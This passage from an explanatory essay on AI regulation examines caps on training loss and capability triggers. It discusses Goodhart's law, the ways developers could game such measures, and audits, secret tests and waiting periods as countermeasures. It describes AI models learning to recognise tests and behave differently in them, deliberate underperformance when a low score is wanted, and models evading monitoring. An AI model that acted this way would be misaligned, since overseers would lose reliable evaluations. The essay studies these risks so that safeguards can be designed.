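This is strong evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A cap on loss might also slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open-weight models, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve their pace. Their progress might slow less than that, because a cap would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement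 learning.

### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that once people know how they are being assessed, they try to improve the measure instead of pursuing the goal behind it. This effect, now called Goodhart's law, explains why an indicator can work well for years and then become less reliable when money or permission depends on it.

Kaplan argues that a developer could get around a cap on loss by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also thinks that the shift to reinforcement learning could make models more likely to act against people's intentions, and says there is evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. If a cap encouraged that shift, it could increase the risk it was meant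 to reduce.

Support for workers could have a similar problem. If extra benefits depended on an employer blaming AI for a layoff, companies that now have little reason to mention AI would have an incentive to blame it. Payroll records would be harder to distort, because employers also use them to pay staff and taxes.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay by Gasser and co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that an AI model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. The essay overstates this by suggesting that models adapt during an evaluation, because a test doesn't normally change the model. Models adapt when developers train them on the test, on similar tasks, or on feedback that rewards the same behaviour.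 Such training is common enough to make the concern serious. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data.

Gasser and co-authors recommend several separate measures instead of one combined score. Kaplan similarly wants to track a fully trained model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures makes gaming harder only if the trigger combines them sensibly. If action requires every measure to pass its limit, a developer can prevent it by holding down just one. If any one measure is enough, the developer has to hold down all of them, but false alarms will be more frequent, as in the invented example.

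Keeping tests secret helps against developers who train on the questions, which is why Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private. Secrecy is less useful when the developer wants a low score, as it would under a limit on capability, because the developer can make a model do badly even on questions it has never seen. The developer may also see the questions when a tester sends them to a model on its servers, so testers need to replace some of them regularly.

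Audits can deal with both problems if auditors have enough access. Auditors could measure every company's loss on the same secret text, which would also make the results easier to compare. Each company now uses its own data and units, so a 0.8 from Anthropic would not mean the same thing as OpenAI's 0.8. Auditors could also check whether a model does much better in ordinary internal use than in the official test. Gasser and co-authors would add regular independent reviews and an expiry date for each test. After that date, officials could use the test only if it still tracked what it was meant to measure.

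Some triggers don't depend on a capability score. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, a company should wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An auditor would have to establish when training ended and when staff began using the model, which is easier than measuring how intelligent it is. A company could try to avoid the wait by claiming that training hasn't finished, so the rule would need to define when training ends.
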